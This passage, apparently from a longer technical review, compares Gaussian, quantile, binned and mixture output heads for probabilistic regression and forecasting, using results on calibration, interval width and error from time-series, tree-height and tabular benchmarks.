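| Stated probability | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual coverage | 31% | 57% | 76% | 89% | 96% | 98% |

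Averaged over the first four columns, coverage is 13 percentage points too high, so the head looks underconfident. But targets fall outside the 99% interval about twice as often as they should.

Adler and colleagues could not have detected such a reversal, because they tested no interval wider than 80%. They suggest that future work test quantile levels such as 0.001 and 0.999, where the three flexible heads might no longer perform equally well.

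Freezing the models has disadvantages too. The features came from models trained with quantile heads, which might favour the new quantile heads, although the Student-t and mixture heads did equally well with the same features. Freezing also hides any problem that arises when a loss trains the whole network. On the sine curve, the Gaussian loss gave the earlier layers too little useful gradient, and in larger versions of Toto the mixture made them unstable. Neither problem could occur here because those layers were frozen. The researchers had planned to include a negative binomial distribution in the mixture, but replaced it with the Laplace distribution because training didn't converge properly, which may be a sign of similar trouble.

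The experiment also compares calibration and median accuracy, but not sharpness. Two heads with the same calibration error can have intervals of different widths.

### When the normal assumption is not to blame

The same paper shows why comparing complete models can be misleading. ARIMA, which assumes normally distributed errors, was underconfident on five of the six real datasets. Adler and colleagues also tested it on simulated noise that was normal and independent. Its intervals were still twice as wide as the correct ones, and their coverage was on average 24 percentage points too high. The assumed distribution had the right shape for this noise, so the fault must have come from another part of the method, such as how it estimated the variance or computed the quantiles.

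On the same simulated noise, N-BEATS was overconfident by 11 points, even though it was trained with the pinball loss. The five pretrained models were within 2 points of correct coverage.

### Tree heights from satellite images

Schrödter and colleagues made a similar comparison on their tree-height network. They chose quantile regression partly because a 2022 study by Angelopoulos and colleagues had found it the best of several methods for tasks in which a network turns one image into another. The other methods included a Gaussian head, a classifier over bins and a direct prediction of the error's size.

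To test this choice, they kept the pretrained network frozen and trained three versions of its head. One predicted the median and ten other quantiles, and another predicted the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The third predicted a log-normal distribution, which assigns no probability to negative heights and has a long right tail. The test data contained about 49,000 height measurements from a laser instrument on the International Space Station.

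| Head | Coverage of 50% interval | Width (m) | Coverage of 80% interval | Width (m) | Coverage of 90% interval | Width (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 70% | 3.93 | 90% | 7.47 | 94% | 9.59 |
| Log-normal | 63% | 3.67 | 89% | 7.24 | 94% | 9.61 |
| Quantile | 49% | 2.69 | 79% | 5.25 | 90% | 7.10 |

The quantile head's coverage was within one percentage point of the stated probability in all three cases. Both parametric heads were underconfident, as the Gaussian head was in the forecasting test.

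The quantile head's 90% intervals are also 26% narrower than the Gaussian head's, but most of this difference comes from the Gaussian intervals covering more than 90% of the measurements. The Gaussian head's 80% intervals and the quantile head's 90% intervals both cover 90% of the measurements, and their widths differ by 5%. At lower coverage, the Gaussian head's intervals are slightly narrower. Its 60% intervals cover 78% of measurements with an average width of 4.91 metres, while the quantile head's 80% intervals cover 79% with an average width of 5.25 metres. The quantile head's main advantage here is therefore calibration. A conformal correction could give a Gaussian head the right average coverage and remove most of the difference in width.

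The quantile head predicted skewed distributions. The upper end of its 90% interval was typically 2.5 metres above the median and the lower end 0.8 metres below it. A normal distribution can't represent this skew. But skewness alone doesn't explain the results, because the log-normal head can represent a right skew and its intervals were still too wide. Measurement errors may have contributed. Schrödter and colleagues found laser readings above 30 metres on cropland, and a few such readings can inflate a predicted variance without changing the quantiles much.

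The quantile head's median also gave better single estimates. Its mean absolute error was 1.88 metres, compared with 2.17 for the Gaussian head and 2.05 for the log-normal head. Its mean squared error was also lower, at 20.3 square metres compared with 22.1 for the Gaussian head and 21.9 for the log-normal head. A median should do well on absolute error, but the lower squared error is surprising because the mean is the ideal prediction for that measure.

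Another version of the experiment allowed for errors in the measurements' recorded locations. During training, each track of laser readings could shift by up to one pixel to the position that best fitted the predictions. With this change, the quantile head's 90% intervals covered 87% of the test measurements and the Gaussian head's covered 93%. Choosing the best-fitting position makes the training errors look smaller, which may explain why coverage fell for all three heads.

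The test nearly isolates the effect of the head, but it covers only one application, and the reported figures don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

With both heads on the same frozen network, the Gaussian head was underconfident. Comparing the quantile network with an earlier global map of tree heights would instead suggest that Gaussian heads are badly overconfident. That map uses an ensemble of Gaussian networks, and its 90% intervals covered only 64% of the measurements in the same test data, despite an average width of 12.8 metres.

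### Which loss gives the best single prediction

Rudenko and colleagues tested whether averaging the outputs of a quantile head gives an accurate single prediction. They trained a plain network with 18 different losses on 41 tabular datasets. For each loss and dataset, they tried up to 100 settings, then trained the network 15 times with the best one.

The following table compares three losses with squared error on the 28 datasets that had at least 1,000 training examples. One loss counts as better than another on a dataset if its average error plus one standard deviation is below the other's average error.

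| Loss | Median reduction in root-mean-square error | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian NLL | 0.02% | 9 | 12 | 7 |
| β-NLL | 0.25% | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| Pinball loss at many levels | 0.47% | 16 | 10 | 2 |

The gains are tiny. If the courier's forecasts had a typical error of 10 minutes, a 0.47% gain would be less than three seconds. The quantile head's consistency is more useful, since it was worse than squared error on only two datasets. The Gaussian head made almost no difference on the median dataset, which fits Jordahn and colleagues' view that its training rarely fails. But it was worse on seven datasets, so it is riskier for a user who also needs an accurate mean.

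This experiment isolates the head and its loss well, but it measures only the error of a single prediction, and the researchers chose every setting to minimise that error. The results therefore don't show which head gives the best intervals.

They do show how much the answer can depend on the rest of the network. On the plain network, a binned head with smoothed targets gained slightly more than the quantile head. On three more advanced architectures, the quantile head gained more:

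| Network | Binned head | Quantile head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.65% | 0.55% |
| TabPack | 0.06% | 0.46% |
| RealMLP | 0.12% | 0.40% |
| TabM | 0.54% | 0.58% |

These figures are median reductions in error across all 41 datasets, relative to squared error. On TabPack, the binned head was worse than squared error on 13 datasets and better on eight.

Changing the optimiser reduced error more than changing the loss did. Replacing AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser, reduced the plain network's error by 1.5% when it still trained on squared error. Keeping AdamW and switching to the pinball loss reduced it by 0.67%.

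When to stop training also matters. In a simulation, Rudenko and colleagues found that a quantile network began to overfit inputs with noisy targets while it was still learning those with less noisy targets, so any single stopping point was a compromise. On the seven largest real datasets, they divided the inputs into five groups by estimated noise and chose a stopping point for each group. This reduced the median error by another 0.18%.

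AdaQR is a modified loss that avoids the need to store several versions of a network, which is impractical. It replaces each observed target with a normal distribution centred on it, and the network learns how wide that distribution should be for each input. Noisy targets get more smoothing, which is meant to delay overfitting. On the 28 larger datasets, AdaQR increased the gain over squared error from 0.39% to 0.97% for TabM, but only from 0.22% to 0.25% for TabPack. So for some networks, changing the details of quantile training makes as much difference as changing the head.

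### Pretrained models for tables

Izbicki and Rodrigues compared complete models on 39 tabular datasets with 50 to 20,000 training examples each. Their benchmark included the quantile-based TabICL, two versions of the bin-based TabPFN, and many different models trained separately on each dataset. The table shows TabICL's average rank, where 1 is best. The density score, another proper scoring rule, depends on the predicted density.

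| Measure | 50 examples | 1,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | Top three | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Density score | 7.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Log-likelihood | 8.2 | 3.8 | 4.3 |

At 20,000 examples, TabICL had the best average rank of all methods on CRPS. On log-likelihood, it was behind both versions of TabPFN and a normalising flow, a network that learns to transform a normal distribution into the target's distribution.

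Izbicki and Rodrigues think the conversion from quantiles to densities explains the difference. They can compute the CRPS directly from the quantiles, but the likelihood depends on the gaps between adjacent quantiles among the 199, so small errors in the quantiles affect it much more. If every second quantile near the median of the courier's 10 km orders is 0.05 minutes too high, the average log-likelihood of outcomes in that range falls by 0.13, but the CRPS rises by less than 0.0001 minutes.

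TabICL's lower rank on likelihood thus partly reflects a real disadvantage of quantile heads, but one that matters only to users who need a density. TabICL's first place on CRPS is more relevant to users who need intervals.

The methods ranked differently on calibration. With 5,000 or more examples, mixture density networks, which have parametric heads, were usually the best calibrated. The two versions of TabPFN ranked between seventh and ninth on average, although they had been among the best with 50 examples. The mixture networks were trained on each dataset, while TabPFN and TabICL used their pretrained weights unchanged, and Izbicki and Rodrigues suspect that this difference explains the result. Despite their good calibration, the mixture networks ranked behind TabICL on the density score at 20,000 examples, with an average rank of 5.8 compared with 2.9.

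### Why these rankings say little about the head

Models with the same type of head can rank far apart in this benchmark. With 1,000 examples, TabPFN-2.5 had an average rank of 2.3 on the density score, while a small network that also predicts bins had 9.1. Among the models that predict quantiles, TabICL had 2.6 and boosted trees with 49 quantiles had 9.1. TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, which are both pretrained, ranked much closer to each other than either did to the model that has the same type of head but no pretraining.

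A test on galaxies shows how much pretraining can help. The task was to predict a galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance, from its brightness in five colour bands. Given 50,000 galaxies, TabPFN had better density scores, likelihoods and CRPS than every competing model trained on all 500,000. An advantage this large could easily hide any effect of the head.

The benchmark contains some evidence that a parametric assumption helps when data is scarce. With 50 examples, a linear model with Student-t errors ranked slightly above TabICL on the density score (6.6 compared with 7.0). On a video-transcoding dataset, a linear model with a log-normal distribution beat a version of TabPFN fine-tuned on real data, especially in the right tail, but that lead disappeared as the training set grew. These results fit the theory that a suitable assumption reduces the amount of data needed, although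 the linear models also had far fewer parameters to learn.

### A binned head that wins on pinball loss

Prior Labs compared its own TabPFN-3, which predicts bins, with TabICLv2 and three other quantile methods on the regression datasets of a public benchmark. The comparison used the pinball loss averaged over levels from 0.1 to 0.9, which is the type of loss TabICLv2 is trained to minimise. TabPFN-3 still came first, with a normalised score close to the maximum of 1.

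Prior Labs concludes that the binned head produces well-calibrated distributions and outperforms dedicated quantile methods. The result shows that a model can achieve a low pinball loss without a quantile head. However, a low loss doesn't establish good calibration, and the quantile levels again leave out the tails.

The test also does not isolate the effect of the head. TabPFN-3 takes much of its architecture from TabICLv2, so the two models are more alike than earlier versions were. But its regression model has 58 million parameters, about twice as many as TabICLv2, and the company trained it on its own synthetic data. Either difference could explain the lower loss.

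The company's forecasting results show that one can infer little from the type of head. It tested a version of TabPFN-3, fine-tuned on synthetic time series, on 100 forecasting tasks. The skill score in the table is the percentage by which a model reduces a scaled pinball loss compared with a forecast that repeats the last season.

| Model | Head | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-TS-3 | Bins | 43.1 |
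| TiRex | Quantiles | 42.6 |
| Toto 1.0 | Student-t mixture | 40.7 |
| TabICLv2 | Quantiles | 30.8 |

The two quantile models, TiRex and TabICLv2, are almost 12 points apart, with the mixture model between them. TiRex was built for time series and TabICLv2 for ordinary tables, and this difference probably matters much more than their shared type of head. The order also depends on the summary measure. TiRex won 83% of its pairwise comparisons with other models, while TabPFN-TS-3 won 74%.

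The development of TabICLv2 provides a more direct comparison of bins and quantiles. According to Rudenko and colleagues, its developers reported that the quantile loss worked better than both squared error and bins. Quantiles may have been the better choice for TabICLv2 even though TabPFN-3, a larger model with different training data, achieved a lower pinball loss using bins.
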